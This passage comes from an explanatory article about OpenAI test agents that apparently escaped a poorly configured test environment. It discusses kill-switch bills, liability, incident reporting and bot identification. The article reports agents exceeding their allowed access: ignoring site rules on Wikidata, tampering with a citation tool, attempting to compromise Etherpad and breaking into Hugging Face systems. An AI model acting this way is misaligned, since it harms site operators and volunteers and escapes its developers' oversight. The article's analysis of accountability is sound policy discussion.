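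In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, is more concerned with what lawmakers will do. She argues that people who think the machine was too powerful will want a kill switch. The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, two members of Congress proposed a bill that would require large AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to US$20 million a day. Klonick thinks a kill switch would miss the actual problem, which was that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and set up its test environment badly, allowing the AI to escape.

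Both views can be right, because a company can lose control of its agents through carelessness. Klonick's explanation seems to cover most of what happened at Wikimedia. Saving a test edit takes little skill, and OpenAI could probably have prevented it with a reliable read-only connection. The use of the citation tool better supports Häggström's view. Few developers would think of a reference tool as a way around their restrictions, so an agent that discovered this had probably gone beyond what its developer foresaw.

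The Foundation called the activity "rogue" but still held OpenAI responsible. It wrote that the company must "acknowledge their responsibility to monitor and prevent these risks", even if the agents had acted unpredictably.

### Whether the agents broke the law

Breaking a website's rules isn't necessarily a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. In 2022, a federal appeals court indicated that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken this law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, but that is a contract matter. By the same reasoning, crawling Wikidata probably wasn't hacking, even if the agents ignored every rule about labels.

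The attempts to compromise Etherpad are more serious because the law also covers attempts, but a prosecutor would have to show that somebody intended them. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, it's hard to say whose intent that would be. A negligence lawsuit wouldn't require proof of intent, but the Foundation would have to show that it was harmed, and it found no sign that anyone had got into its systems.

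OpenAI would probably contest any claim of hacking. According to The Next Web, it contested such a claim about the German wiki before it had reviewed the researchers' report.

### Who should bear the cost

At a minimum, the Foundation wants sites to be able to identify AI systems easily and "choose how they interact with our services". If an agent identifies itself, Wikimedia could set a speed limit, suggest a database dump, or let it continue. Otherwise, engineers have to guess what it is from its pattern of requests.

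Labels alone wouldn't be enough, because malicious operators have repeatedly copied those of well-known crawlers to avoid bans, according to *Bot traffic*, a page of the Foundation's technical documentation on Wikitech. The page recommends that operators also publish a file of the network addresses they use. OpenAI could add the machines on which it tests agents to the list it keeps for its official crawlers.

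OpenAI might have reasons not to let websites recognise its test agents. A website that recognised them could show them different pages, which would make the tests a poor guide to how the agents cope with the ordinary web.

Sam Altman's remark about accepting "some bad things" was almost certainly not a response to Wikimedia, although it reads like one at the end of Greig's article. Greig dates the interview to Monday 5 October, the day of the Foundation's statement, but Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) links to a Politico article whose web address gives the date as 4 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* that Altman was talking about AI in general, in an interview that also covered his differences with Anthropic over regulation. He did not extend this acceptance to catastrophic risks or a loss of control, according to Sunil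 (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*.

Altman's own exception might cover an agent that tampers with a stranger's citation tool, if that counts as being out of control, even on a small scale. If the agent is just a faulty product, the tampering is presumably one of the bad things he wants people to accept. In either case, the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. A volunteer who spends an evening undoing an agent's edits is bearing part of the burden of OpenAI's work without having agreed to it. The Foundation made much the same point when it wrote that the burden "is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations".

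In the week before the October statement, senators suggested making AI companies legally liable, which would put some of that cost back on the companies. Klonick also proposes liability, and notes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover systems that companies use only internally, such as the models in the Hugging Face attack.

Wikimedia would probably gain less from liability than Hugging Face, whose systems the agents broke into. Wikimedia seems to have lost mostly staff time, and to claim for the outage, it would have to prove that OpenAI's traffic had caused at least part of it. Klonick also wants mandatory incident reports, which might help Wikimedia more, because OpenAI would have to tell the affected sites what its agents had done instead of leaving them to find out. The threshold for a report would have to be low, though, to cover a few changed settings on a citation tool.
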